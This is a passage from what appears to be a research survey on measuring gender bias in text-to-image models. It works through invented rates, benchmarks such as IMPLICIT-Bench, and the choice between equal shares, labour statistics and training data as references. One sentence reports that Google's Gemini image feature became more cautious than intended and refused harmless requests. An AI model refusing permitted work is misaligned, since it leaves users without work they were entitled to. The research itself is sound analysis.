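In case A, 40 per cent of the neutral pictures show a kitchen (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40). Women in kitchens make up 30 per cent of all the neutral pictures, so women are 75 per cent of the people in kitchens, compared with a third of the people in other rooms. A simple count across all the neutral pictures would find equal numbers of women and men.

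Neutral pictures can resemble masculine ones merely because most of them show men. If 90 per cent of the neutral pictures showed men and the kitchen rates stayed as in case A, a kitchen would appear in 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24 per cent of them. This is close to the 20 per cent for "man" and far from the 60 per cent for "woman". In general, if *p* is the share of neutral pictures that show women and D is the gap between the feminine and masculine rates, the neutral rate lies *p*D from the masculine rate and (1 − *p*)D from the feminine rate.

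This could explain much of what Wu and colleagues found in their triplet study, where the neutral pictures were mostly closer to the masculine ones in their objects and overall appearance. They compared whole sets of pictures, so testing the explanation would require sorting the neutral pictures by perceived gender, then comparing those of women with the feminine pictures and those of men with the masculine ones.

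The mix of men and women in the generated pictures can't explain why "person" was closer to "man" in the text embedding of Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the encoder computes that embedding before the model generates any picture. If the two are causally linked, the embedding is one reason the model draws men.

A model need not behave as such a mixture, and the strictest version of the idea doesn't fit the results for the COCO prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.0. Suppose every neutral picture had exactly the same objects as either the feminine or the masculine picture from the same seed. Its similarity would be 1 with one of them and *s* with the other, where *s* is the similarity between the two gendered pictures. The two average similarities would then add up to 1 plus the average of *s*. For the COCO prompts they were 0.512 and 0.531, so the average of *s* would be only 0.043. Pictures of women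 and men from the same caption would then have almost no objects in common, which is implausible when the caption names some of them. The word "person" must therefore have effects of its own. For the single prompt about falling balloons, which Wu and colleagues ran with 1,000 seeds, the similarities were 0.733 and 0.773. These imply an average *s* of about 0.51, so the strict version remains possible for that prompt.

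A looser version requires only that the frequencies match over many seeds. Researchers could test it by using each object to estimate the share of women:

*p* = [P(*K* | neutral) − P(*K* | masculine)] / D

With the invented rates above, the share of women calculated from kitchens is 0.04 / 0.40, or 10 per cent. If handbags in the same pictures gave a share of 45 per cent, the mixture could not explain both results, because it allows only one share of women.

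### Why the two biases tend to occur together

An association in the training data is symmetric. If kitchens are more common in photographs of women than in photographs of men, women are also more common in photographs with kitchens than in photographs without them. A model that learns the association can show both biases.

It will still not appear equally strong under the two definitions. Suppose women are 30 per cent of the people in a set of photographs taken in homes, and kitchens appear with 60 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men (again invented). Women are then 56 per cent of the people in kitchens and 18 per cent of the people elsewhere. A model that reproduced these shares would look nearly unbiased for "a person in a kitchen" when compared with an even split, because the association between kitchens and women almost cancels out the general surplus of men. The same thing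 may have happened with the flutes and violins in the study by Girrbach and colleagues.

Some evidence links the two biases across jobs. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had four models draw 50 pairs of pictures for each of 20 jobs. Each pair showed a woman and a man and used the same seed. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, described every picture without mentioning gender. The researchers used these descriptions to list features, such as holding a tool or posing for the camera, and then checked each picture for them. In all four models, the men were more often doing the job, while the women were more often idle or posing. The difference in posture, activity and objects tended to be larger in jobs where fewer women work in the United States. The rank correlations ranged from −0.40 to −0.65 and were significant for three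 of the four models.

Jobs with few women are also the ones where neutral prompts usually produce men, so the two biases may well be strongest in the same jobs. But Chakraborty and colleagues compared the differences between gendered pictures with labour statistics, not with the models' own defaults. A direct test would correlate the share of women in each job's neutral pictures with how much that job's gendered pictures differ.

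They also found that gender and layout take shape at about the same time. The difference in layout between a woman's and a man's picture reached about 80 per cent of its final size within the first 10 to 20 per cent of the denoising steps, and gender became recognisable at around the same point. One experiment used the prompt for a man in the early steps and the prompt for a woman in the rest. The pictures kept most of the man's layout, and in three of the four models only 50 to 81 per cent of them showed a woman. In the fourth model, PixArt-Σ, gender takes shape later. So the same few steps can determine both biases, although the two are separate quantities.

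### When the model ignores the gender word

If a user asks for a woman and gets a man, neither definition applies. Context-to-gender bias requires a neutral prompt, and gender-to-context bias doesn't cover the person's gender because that isn't part of the context. Dai and colleagues report that Qwen-Image, an open model, generated a man for "a mover helping with relocation" and still generated a man for "a woman mover helping with relocation" in every picture they sampled.

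Their benchmark, IMPLICIT-Bench, measures how often requests of this kind fail. It starts from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of sentence pairs that people wrote to test language models for stereotypes. A language model reduced each pair to a contrast, such as a mover who is a man or a woman, and wrote a neutral, an agreeing and a contradicting prompt for the same scene. Qwen-Image drew each prompt with three seeds, and two vision-language models rated how stereotypical every picture was, from 0 to 5. With *r* for the rating, Dai and colleagues calculated

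Δ = |*r*(neutral) − *r*(contradicting)| − |*r*(neutral) − *r*(agreeing)|

A positive Δ means that the neutral picture is closer to the stereotypical one. The benchmark includes only triplets that received a positive average from at least one of the two judges, which left 1,831 of 4,705. Its scenes were therefore selected because Qwen-Image seemed to have a stereotyped default, and its percentages don't describe prompts in general. The tendencies were real, however. With new seeds, 61 per cent of a sample of kept triplets leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 9 per cent of rejected ones.

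A judge labelled each picture with one of the two attributes or "neither", without knowing which attribute was the stereotype. Of the neutral pictures from Qwen-Image, 52 per cent showed the stereotype and 5 per cent showed its opposite. The next table groups the triplets by the strength of this default and gives the results for the other two prompts.

| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Triplets | Agreeing request succeeds | Contradicting request succeeds | Contradicting request produces the stereotype |
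|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| One or two | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| All three | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| All triplets | 1,830 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 16.7% |

Where the default was strongest, requests succeeded 97 per cent of the time when they agreed with it and 54 per cent of the time when they contradicted it. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because grouping cases by the strength of the default itself raises the 97 per cent figure. A model that draws something without being asked will nearly always draw it on request. Requests that contradicted a strong default succeeded at least as often as requests that contradicted a weak one.

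The last column is better evidence that defaults override requests. Where there was no default, about 5 per cent of the failed contradicting requests produced the stereotype, and the rest showed neither attribute. Where the default was strongest, two thirds of the failures produced the stereotype. The problem was worse in Stable Diffusion 3, which wasn't used in the selection. For its strongest defaults, contradicting requests succeeded in 38 per cent of pictures and produced the stereotype in 48 per cent. Dai and colleagues note that these correlations don't prove that the default causes the failures.

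Only a fifth of the benchmark's triplets, 370, are labelled "gender", one of its 11 types of stereotype. In these, both requests succeeded with the same seed in 53 per cent of cases according to one judge and 44 per cent according to another. At least one request therefore failed about half the time, but these figures don't show which one. Dai and colleagues don't break down the 97 and 54 per cent figures by type. The labels are also imprecise, because they come from the two source collections. One "gender" triplet contrasts wealthy gentlemen with homeless gentlemen, so both requests are for men.

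Models seem to ignore gender words much less often in plain job prompts. Chakraborty and colleagues used CLIP to check the people in their pictures and found the requested gender in 97 per cent of cases with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and in 100 per cent with the three other models. They did not test Qwen-Image, so the difference could come from the models as well as from the selected scenes.

An ignored gender word also distorts the measurement of gender-to-context bias. Suppose a share *e* of the pictures for "woman" show men, and these men have the same surroundings as the men for "man". If D is the gap when the model draws the requested gender, the measured gap is

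D(measured) = (1 − *e*) D

If *e* is 1, the two prompts give the same pictures and the gap disappears. A model that always draws a man, whatever gender the prompt specifies, would have no gender-to-context bias. Studies that take the person's gender from the prompt, as Zhang and colleagues do, should therefore also report how often the model follows the gender word.

Dai and colleagues also tried to weaken the defaults by shifting the neutral prompt's text embedding away from the stereotype. When they used each triplet's own two explicit prompts to set the direction, the average stereotype rating fell from 3.39 to 1.99, but the share of pictures that still matched the neutral prompt fell from 87.5 to 67.5 per cent. These results cover all types of stereotype, but they suggest it is hard to change a person's attributes this way without also changing the scene.

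### Two people in one picture

Both definitions assume a picture with one person, or several of the same gender. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* tests prompts that ask for two people in different roles, such as "one CEO on the left and one assistant on the right". It used every pairing of a job that people associate with men and one that they associate with women, from lists of 20 each and in both orders, which gave 800 prompts for DALL-E 3. Human annotators judged the gender of each figure. The paper's Stereotype Score adds 1 for every figure who matches the stereotype, subtracts 1 for every figure who doesn't, and takes the average, here multiplied by 100.

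The score was 10 when DALL-E 3 drew one person at a time and 47 when it drew pairs. If every figure counts as either a woman or a man, one can convert the scores into shares of women:

| | Jobs associated with men | Jobs associated with women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 65% | 75% | 70% |
| Two people | 25% | 73% | 49% |

Most people pictured alone were women, whatever the job. In pictures of pairs, women and men were almost equally common overall, but they mostly had jobs stereotypical of their gender. Someone who only counted women and men across all the pictures might therefore conclude that the paired prompts had removed the bias. Rank had a similar but smaller effect. When prompts paired a higher position with a lower one, such as an accounting manager and an assistant, the score rose from 5 to 19, and men's share of the higher positions rose from about 36 to 60 per cent.

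This is context-to-gender bias if the definition is applied to each figure separately, by measuring how often the CEO is a woman. The bias disappears if the definition is applied to the whole picture, because one woman and one man are balanced. A count that excludes mixed-gender pictures, like the one by Girrbach and colleagues, cannot detect the problem.

The results come from a single model, because Stable Diffusion failed to draw most of the pairs. They may also depend on how OpenAI's system rewrote the prompts. The system often specified a gender when Hammad and Sowah asked for one person, and may have done so less often for pairs.

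When the prompt does specify gender, a two-person picture can show gender-to-context bias within a single image. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) used prompts that described two people but left open which of them had a certain trait or role. They then checked whether the model assigned it to the person the stereotype suggests. For each of seven kinds of bias, including gender, they had ten prompts in English and ten in Korean, and they asked for a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. Across all seven kinds, an average of 26 per cent of the photographs from four commercial models, including GPT-Image-2, were biased. The share was about 10 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18 points higher for comics.

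Some characters had the same role but different stories. When a blind person depended on others, the pictures showed practical help with everyday tasks, but when a female nurse did, they showed emotional vulnerability or reliance on a man. Counting objects or checking who had been given the dependent role would miss this difference.

Two open models, FLUX.1-Dev and SDXL, produced almost no biased results, but Park and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to draw what the prompts described. A model that ignores gender words scores well for the same reason.

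### Lower quality for one gender

A model might put women and men in identical kitchens but draw the women with distorted hands or blurred faces. The proportions of women and men and the objects around them would be the same, so neither definition covers the difference. Wu and colleagues therefore put quality metrics in a third group, separate from the metrics for the two biases. Their examples include Naik and Nushi, who compared generated pictures with real ones for gendered job prompts, and Lee and colleagues, who measured how well pictures matched prompts that differed in gender.

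These measures of quality can also reflect bias. Naik and Nushi used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of pictures using features extracted by an image-recognition network. A large distance between generated and real pictures of female engineers could come from badly drawn faces. It could also come from gender-to-context bias, if the generated women are well drawn but pose while the real engineers work. Similarly, scores for how well a picture fits its prompt can fall when the model draws the wrong gender.

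Poor image quality can also look like gender-to-context bias. Suppose a model draws an umbrella in 80 per cent of its pictures for both genders, but the pictures of women are blurrier. If the detector recognises 95 per cent of the umbrellas in pictures of men and 75 per cent of those in pictures of women, it will find umbrellas in 76 per cent of the men's pictures and 60 per cent of the women's. The gap of 16 points would come entirely from the difference in image quality.

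### Sexualised depiction

Clothing is part of the context, so a model that shows women nude more often than men has gender-to-context bias. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports an extreme example. It tested the ten most downloaded image models on CivitAI, a website where users share modified versions of models such as Stable Diffusion. The prompts were the single words "woman" and "man", with the same starting noise for both. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The original Stable Diffusion models showed a smaller difference. The test was small and the paper gives no rates, but the difference appeared even though the prompts mentioned no scene or job.

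The definition covers nudity that appears only with women but doesn't reflect how serious it is, since veils that appear only with women get the same bias score.

The size of such a gap can depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. In plain portraits, Chakraborty and colleagues found bare shoulders about 60 percentage points more often for women than for men. The gap vanished when the prompt named a job, because the people wore work clothes. The gaps in activity and head position did the opposite and appeared only with a job. To separate the two effects, they subtracted the gap without a job from the gap with one:

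Role-specific gap = D(with job) − D(without job)

For bare shoulders this is about −60 points, and for activity it is close to the full gap. Jobs remove one difference and create another, which a single figure for a model's gender-to-context bias would not show. Age was more consistent, with women looking younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and model, by 1.8 to 9.1 years on average. They already looked younger in plain portraits.

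Automatic detectors of sexual content are a weak basis for such comparisons. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) uses one to compare women and men but warns that these detectors tend to flag women more often, so part of any gap may come from the detector. Human ratings don't always show the expected pattern. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), negatively worded prompts led to more sexualised pictures regardless of gender, and raters found pictures of women relatively unsexualised when the wording was neutral. The description of the person may therefore matter as much as the gender word.

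### How two surveys sort these cases

Wan and colleagues use seven headings for gender bias. The counts below are the numbers of papers they list under each heading, and a paper can appear under several.

| Heading | Papers | What the studies mostly measure | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default generation | 8 | gender shares for prompts such as "a person" | context-to-gender |
| Occupational association | 23 | gender shares for jobs | context-to-gender |
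| Characteristics and interests | 9 | gender shares for words such as "intelligent" | context-to-gender |
| Stereotypical objects | 3 | objects by gender, or gender by object | both |
| Image quality | 2 | quality by gender | neither |
| Power dynamics | 1 | gender by rank in pictures of two people | context-to-gender, for each figure |
| Explicit content | 2 | sexual or harmful content by gender | partly gender-to-context |

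This scheme covers quality and power, which the two definitions handle badly, but it makes gender-to-context bias hard to find. The clothing study by Zhang and colleagues, one of the clearest examples of that bias, appears under occupations and under characteristics and interests but not under objects. The counts also show that researchers had covered the field unevenly by 2024, with 23 papers on jobs and one on power.

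Wu and colleagues instead sort metrics by direction, but they put some under the wrong bias. For example, they place the Stereotype Score for two-person pictures with the gender-to-context metrics, although its prompts contain no gender word. The mistake comes from grouping metrics by the kind of statistic, since the same statistic can measure either bias. A chi-square test can compare the numbers of women and men in pictures from a neutral prompt, or the objects in pictures from two gendered prompts.

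Sorting studies by their prompts and by what they count gives four cases:

| | Counting women and men | Counting the rest of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompts | context-to-gender bias | associations within the pictures, such as women being 75 per cent of the people in kitchens |
| Gendered prompts | whether the model follows the gender word | gender-to-context bias |

The "woman mover" belongs in the bottom left cell, and the study of smiles by Sun and colleagues in the top right. Comparing the women and men a model draws from prompts that don't specify gender can mislead in a way that comparing gendered prompts can't. Suppose a model draws women for "a nurse" and men for "a miner", and nurses of either gender smile more than miners. If the images are pooled across jobs, the women will smile more than the men even if adding a gender word to the prompt has no effect on smiling.

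## Equal shares, labour statistics or training data: the dispute over the right gender balance

If a model shows nine men and one woman in every ten pictures of a pilot, that could count as bias against women, bias in their favour or no bias. The answer depends on the reference distribution, meaning the gender shares that researchers compare the pictures with. Wu and colleagues define context-to-gender bias as a departure from equal probabilities for women and men. Other researchers compare a model's pictures with the real workforce or with the model's training data. Prompts about historical events seem to need a separate reference.

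Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) survey these choices in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*. They call equal shares "demographic parity" and agreement with an outside source, such as US labour statistics, "proportional representation". They criticise studies that adopt equal shares without justification.

### One result under two standards

Suppose women make up 5 per cent of the workers in an occupation, and a model draws 10 women and 90 men in 100 pictures of it. That is 40 women too few by the standard of equal shares, but five too many, or double the right number, by the standard of the actual workforce.

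*INFELM* (2025), a framework for testing image models, has a formula that accepts any reference. If *n*(*g*) is the number of pictures showing group *g*, *N* the total and *p*(*g*) the expected share, then

*b* = (1/*Z*) Σ | *n*(*g*)/*N* − *p*(*g*) |

*Z* is the largest value the sum could take, so *b* runs from 0 to 1. For equal shares, the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and *Z* is 1. For the workforce, the sum is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, and *Z* is 1.9, the sum if every picture showed a woman.

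| Reference | Women expected | Women drawn | Difference | *b* | Women allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 10 | 40 too few | 0.80 | 40 to 60 |
| Workforce | 5 | 10 | 5 too many | 0.05 | 4 to 6 |

The last column applies *INFELM*'s tolerance, under which a model is biased for a group if the group's share differs from the expected share by more than a fifth of the expected share. The invented model fails both tests, but in opposite directions.

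The tolerance works poorly when the expected share is small. If a model drew women with a probability of exactly 5 per cent, the number of women in 100 pictures would still fall outside the range of 4 to 6 about half the time. The same pictures can also fail the rule for women and pass it for men, because 10 women is twice the expected 5, while 90 men is well within a fifth of the expected 95.

Naik and Nushi, whose results Smith and colleagues cite, allowed a margin of 5 per cent either side of US workforce figures, and only 8 of 43 occupations fell within it. If the 5 per cent means percentage points, the invented model would just pass. So researchers have to choose a margin as well as a reference. Smith and colleagues found that many studies name a target without a cut-off, which they call "target fairness", and that few specify how far a model may depart from the target, which they call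 "threshold fairness".

### Equal shares or the real workforce

The best argument for equal shares is that a neutral prompt doesn't specify gender, so there is no reason for the images to favour either women or men. Equal shares also require no data, so a researcher can apply the standard to "a person reading" as easily as to "a surgeon". The main objection is that a prompt can carry information about gender without a gender word. For example, most builders are men, so a reader who saw a hundred generated pictures of building sites, half of them showing women, could get a false idea of the industry.

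The best argument for matching workforce statistics is accuracy. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which pictures changed people's beliefs about the make-up of real groups. These studies give a reason to care about the choice of gender balance, but they can support either side. If pictures of builders shape beliefs about builders, showing equal numbers of men and women may lead people to overestimate the number of women in construction, while matching the workforce may make the present imbalance seem natural.

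The main objection to using workforce shares is that who does a job now partly reflects discrimination and unequal opportunity, so a model that follows those shares will reproduce the effects of both.

Labour statistics are also hard to use in practice. None exist for most of the activities, places and objects that Girrbach and colleagues tested. For jobs, the figures depend on the country and the year, and *The Digital Mirror* counted Ideogram as fair on the basis of Finnish figures. Job titles can also be too vague to look up. When Wang and Russakovsky tried to match 40 occupations to US statistics, they had to drop eight, including "attendant", which could mean a flight attendant or a parking attendant.

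### The same outputs under four references

Wang and Russakovsky needed those statistics for a demonstration with FitBERT, a language model that fills gaps in sentences. They made 20 templates by combining "is" or "was" with one of ten common adjectives, and filled them with 32 occupations, as in "he was a good cook". They used the model's probabilities for the missing word to calculate how strongly it associated each occupation with "he" or "she". They then applied their directional measure of amplification, which compares such associations with those in a reference.

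FitBERT's outputs stayed the same, and only the reference changed. A positive score means the occupation predicts the pronoun more strongly in the model than in the reference, and a negative score means it does so less strongly.

| Reference | Amplification, occupation to pronoun | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, "he" and "she" | +0.137 | 0.023 |
| Equal shares, "he", "she" and "they" | +0.091 | 0.015 |
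| Wikipedia | +0.037 | 0.031 |
| US labour force, 2016 | −0.125 | 0.003 |

Wang and Russakovsky found strong amplification when they used equal shares as the reference, but none when they used labour statistics, which gave a clearly negative score. The equal-shares result also depended on whether "they" was an option. The Wikipedia figure is the roughest because it is based on how often an occupation appears near a gendered word, so "She went to see the doctor" would count as evidence of a female doctor.

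The negative score doesn't mean that FitBERT treats women and men fairly. Wang and Russakovsky point out that it favours "he" overall, which amplifies the association for some jobs and weakens it for others. An invented example with two jobs shows how a model can lean towards men in both and still get a negative score:

| Job | Expected pronoun | Share in workforce | Share in model | Score against workforce | Score against equal shares |
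|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | she | 90% | 60% | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Carpenter | he | 97% | 98% | +0.01 | +0.48 |
| Average | | | | −0.145 | +0.29 |

The model makes both jobs more male than they are. This slightly strengthens the association between carpenters and men, but it weakens the strong association between nurses and women by more. Wang and Russakovsky write that the two effects roughly cancel out in their data, but a score of −0.125 suggests that the reductions were considerably larger than the increases.

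They conclude that the right reference depends on the model's purpose and the culture where it is used. The demonstration supports at least the weaker claim that nobody can judge whether a model is biased from its outputs alone. It concerns text, but a researcher who uses a neutral image prompt must also choose a reference.

### Which part of the training data?

Comparing a model with its training data separates the gender imbalances it copied from those it added. This helps developers, because better data would correct a copied imbalance but might not correct an added one. The training data has a weakness as a standard of fairness, though, because any imbalance the model copied counts as fair. The standard is also hard to apply, because the share of women among "the engineers in the training data" depends on which engineers one counts.

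Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, demonstrated this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and LAION, the public collection of captioned pictures on which developers trained both. They chose 62 occupations and four neutral prompts, such as "A photo of the face of" followed by the occupation, and generated 500 pictures for each combination. For comparison, they took 500 training pictures per occupation whose captions mentioned it. CLIP classified the gender of the people in both sets. With *G* as the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* as the percentage in the training pictures, they calculated

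*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

If women make up 10 per cent of the generated engineers and 25 per cent of the engineers in the training pictures, their shares are 40 and 25 points below an equal split, so *A* is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The formula therefore still measures distance from equal shares, although it is meant to compare the model with its data.

In the first comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify the gender imbalance in its training data by 12.57 points on average. But the prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5 per cent of the training captions did. Caption writers also tended to mention gender when it was unexpected. For example, 68 per cent of the training pictures of female mechanics had a gender word in the caption, compared with 30 per cent of those of male mechanics.

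For engineers, the effect was large enough to explain the whole gap. Women made up 40 per cent of engineers in images whose captions included a gender word, and 10 per cent in images whose captions did not. When prompted without a gender word, the model also produced 10 per cent women.

A job title could also mean different things in the training captions and in the generated pictures. Captions with "president" often referred to the head of a company or an association, but the model mostly drew heads of state when given that word as a prompt. Seshadri and colleagues therefore tried comparing the generated pictures only with training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts.

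| Training pictures used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared in the last comparison. The rest varied with the prompt. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, it was 1.1 points with "A photo of the face of", which is compatible with zero, and 8.7 points with "A portrait photo of", which is not.

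In a final test, they used the training captions as prompts and generated ten pictures for each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, but many of the captions specified a gender, which the model followed 98 per cent of the time. The figure for captions without gender words, 2.05 points, is therefore a better measure of the model's own tendency. Both figures are small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

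Smith and colleagues cite this study as an example of amplification. They use its figures of 10 and 25 per cent for engineers but leave out the correction. Seshadri and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that most of the difference came from comparing dissimilar texts. However, their averages exclude occupations in which the training pictures leaned towards one gender and the generated pictures towards the other, so they don't cover every way the generated pictures can differ from the training data.

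The correction changes the explanation of the imbalance but not its size. A user who asks for an engineer still gets a picture of a woman one time in ten. Pictures whose captions omit gender are also an odd standard, because caption writers omitted it more often when it was the expected one, so a model that matches those pictures has learned whom the writers call simply "an engineer".

### What users expect and what Google said it wanted

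One possible standard is the gender balance the user expects. The best argument for it is that users have different purposes. A teacher making a poster about careers may want equal numbers of women and men, while a journalist illustrating an article about the shortage of female pilots may want the real proportions. But a short prompt seldom states the purpose, and an expectation can itself be a stereotype. If most users picture a man when they type "a surgeon", a model built to meet their expectations will draw men.

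Researchers know little about these preferences. Wan and colleagues' survey of bias research found that very few studies had considered them when designing a remedy. *Stereotypes and Smut*, which asked non-binary people how they would like to be represented, was one of the exceptions.

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose the target: equal shares, real-world proportions in a particular country or worldwide, or a custom mix. If the choice requires statistics, a language model looks them up and returns them with sources and a confidence score. Their program then writes prompts that name the groups, such as "a doctor with dark skin", and divides the pictures among the groups in the chosen proportions. Afterwards it compares the observed shares *p* with the chosen shares *q* by adding the squared differences, Σ(*p* − *q*)².

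Nizam and Davis mostly test skin tone, but their method would work the same way for gender. They don't claim to know the correct target, and they accept that a user may choose a biased one. Letting users choose reduces the dispute but doesn't remove it, because the system still needs defaults. Unless they specified otherwise, Nizam and Davis used worldwide statistics in their experiments where these were available. For prompts with no reliable population statistics, such as "a smiling person", the system uses equal shares unless the user sets another mix.

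Companies have to choose a default for millions of users. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google wants its Gemini app to account for users who ask for football players, or for a person walking a dog, and may want "a range of people". These users probably don't want only one ethnicity "or any other characteristic". Google also aims to give an accurate picture to users who specify a type of person or a particular cultural or historical context.

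This aim is looser than the numerical standards, because Raghavan gives no proportions. It also concerns what one user receives, whereas the definition of context-to-gender bias concerns probabilities over many pictures. If a model draws women and men with equal probability and a user requests four pictures, all four will show the same gender one time in eight. If the model matches a workforce that is 5 per cent women, all four will show men 81 per cent of the time. A developer who wants every user to see a range would have to coordinate the pictures in a set.

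A stated aim may also differ from what a product does. In Balestrio's audit, nearly two years after Raghavan's post, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated women in more than nine out of ten pictures. Balestrio tested the image model, not the app, but a default that strong is hard to reconcile with the aim of showing a range of people.

### When history supplies the answer

Raghavan wrote the post because Gemini had failed on historical prompts. Google had launched the feature three weeks before the post and suspended its pictures of people in February 2024. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) reports that Gemini produced racially diverse groups when asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era and included non-white people among the Founding Fathers of the United States. The controversy was mainly about race, but the same problem arises with gender, since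 nearly all of those soldiers and all of the Founding Fathers were men.

According to Raghavan, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He also said the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. On this account, the mistake was applying a rule for open prompts to prompts that weren't open, so the rule could still be right for open prompts.

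Historical accuracy has a clear advantage over the other references because some prompts, such as a request for the signing of a particular treaty, have a factual answer. But it is hard to know which prompts it should apply to. "A medieval doctor" could refer to many people in many places, and records of the period may have left out women who practised.

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a request for diversity reduces historical accuracy. The researchers used a language model to propose historical events and groups of participants, and then to label, from Wikipedia passages, which genders or races took part and which formed the majority. This gave 156 cases for gender and 600 for race. They asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to show the faces of representative members of each group, with and without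 an added request for diversity. One version of the request said that people of any gender could belong to the group. They classified the faces with FairFace.

The table gives the gender results for that version. "Surplus" is the average number of genders in a picture minus the number in the historical record, divided by two.

| Model and prompt | Majority gender correct | Genders present correct | Surplus |
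|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, plain | 84.6% | 71.8% | 16.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, diversity request | 82.3% | 70.7% | 20.3% |
| DALL-E 3, plain | 82.8% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| DALL-E 3, diversity request | 81.3% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| DALL-E 3, diversity request and facts from Wikipedia | 85.9% | 79.3% | 0.9% |

With DALL-E 3, the request added people of a gender that, according to the record, had not taken part, but it hardly changed which gender was in the majority. The surplus of 21.1 per cent means that, on balance, about 42 in every 100 pictures had one gender too many, compared with about 10 for the plain prompt. Stable Diffusion's pictures changed much less, perhaps because they already had more surplus genders.

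The study reports that diversity requests increased the departure from the real level of diversity by 182 per cent. This headline figure is the average of four relative increases for DALL-E 3, two for race and two for gender. The race increases are 50 and 63 per cent, but the gender increases are above 300 per cent, mostly because the surplus of gender diversity started so low. One of the gender results is also doubtful. For the request for people "from diverse gender groups", the paper prints identical figures for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion in all four of its measures, possibly because of a copying error.

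Across both versions of the request, pictures became more diverse in 38.6 per cent of the gender cases, and in about two thirds of those they also became less accurate. If a user asks for diverse genders and the model shows women, it is arguably following the request. The loss of accuracy is a stronger objection when a company adds the request without the user's knowledge.

The last row of the table suggests that a model can stay historically accurate even when asked for diversity. Wan and colleagues had a language model read the relevant Wikipedia passages and add information about the participants to the prompt. Accuracy was then slightly higher than with the plain prompt. This approach is promising for well-documented events, but it depends on a record of who took part.

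### No preference, or no visible gender

Some people would say that a model should have no preference, which can mean either equal shares of men and women or that the context makes no difference to gender. A model that drew 40 per cent women for engineers, nurses and every other job would meet the second standard but not the first. The second is appealing because it separates stereotypes from a general surplus of men or women, and it fits the name "context-to-gender". It is too weak on its own, because a model that drew 5 per cent women for every job would also meet it.

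Another possibility is to leave gender unclear in the picture, as the prompt does. In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) propose visually ambiguous pictures as one strategy for prompts that leave details open, and a set of diverse pictures as another. An ambiguous picture doesn't add a gender that the user didn't ask for. This can work well for a distant figure in a landscape or a motorcyclist in a helmet, but it is of little use for a portrait. Viewers may also guess the person's gender, as some people did when they captioned Bhargava's example of a motorcyclist whose gender was unclear.

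Under the definition of context-to-gender bias, a model that never drew a recognisable woman or man would be unbiased, because both probabilities would be zero. The usual estimate of women's share would be undefined. A set of diverse pictures avoids both problems, but someone must then decide how many of them should show women.

### Whether equality belongs in the definition

Context-to-gender bias could be defined relative to a target that each researcher states. If *r*(*n*) is the share of women that a researcher considers right for the neutral prompt *n*, a model is biased relative to *r* when the share of women in its images differs from *r*(*n*). The definition by Wu and colleagues is the case in which *r*(*n*) is always 0.5. Two researchers who disagreed about the right share of women in images of pilots could then agree on the share the model produced and argue openly about *r*.

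The drawback is that a company could choose a reference that suited its own model. Equal shares leave no such choice, and they are the only numerical reference here that covers every prompt without further data. These are good reasons to keep equality as the standard starting point, though it need not also be the goal. Smith and colleagues reserve "bias" for a measured disparity and "fairness" for a comparison with a stated ideal. Seshadri and colleagues take a similar approach, measuring distance from 50 per cent to answer a question about training data.

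The definition needs an exception for prompts whose subject determines the gender. If "A pope at a window" counts as neutral because it contains none of the usual gender words, the definition classifies a model as biased for correctly drawing only men.

Researchers who use equal shares as their reference should also publish the percentage of women for each prompt, so that readers can compare the results with a different reference. A set of 100 pictures showing 10 women is as far from equal shares as a set showing 90. But in an occupation where women hold 5 per cent of the jobs, the first set is 5 percentage points from the workforce figure and the second is 85.

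## When a difference between images of women and men is a bias

The definition of gender-to-context bias sets no target share, so the disagreement is about which changes to the rest of the picture count as bias. Wu and colleagues found very different kinds of change when they tested Stable Diffusion. Dresses, kitchenware and smiles were more common with feminine prompts. In one prompt set, instruments appeared about five times as often for women as for men, and the kind of instrument could change too. In the same set, stone buildings appeared only with masculine prompts. The building result may be due to chance, but it is a useful test case if we assume it is real.

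### Any difference, a stereotype or a harm

On the broadest view, every systematic difference is a bias. The argument for this "difference view" has four steps:

1. The two prompts are identical apart from the gender word.
2. The gender word gives information only about the person's gender.
3. A model that follows the prompts therefore has no reason to change anything else systematically.
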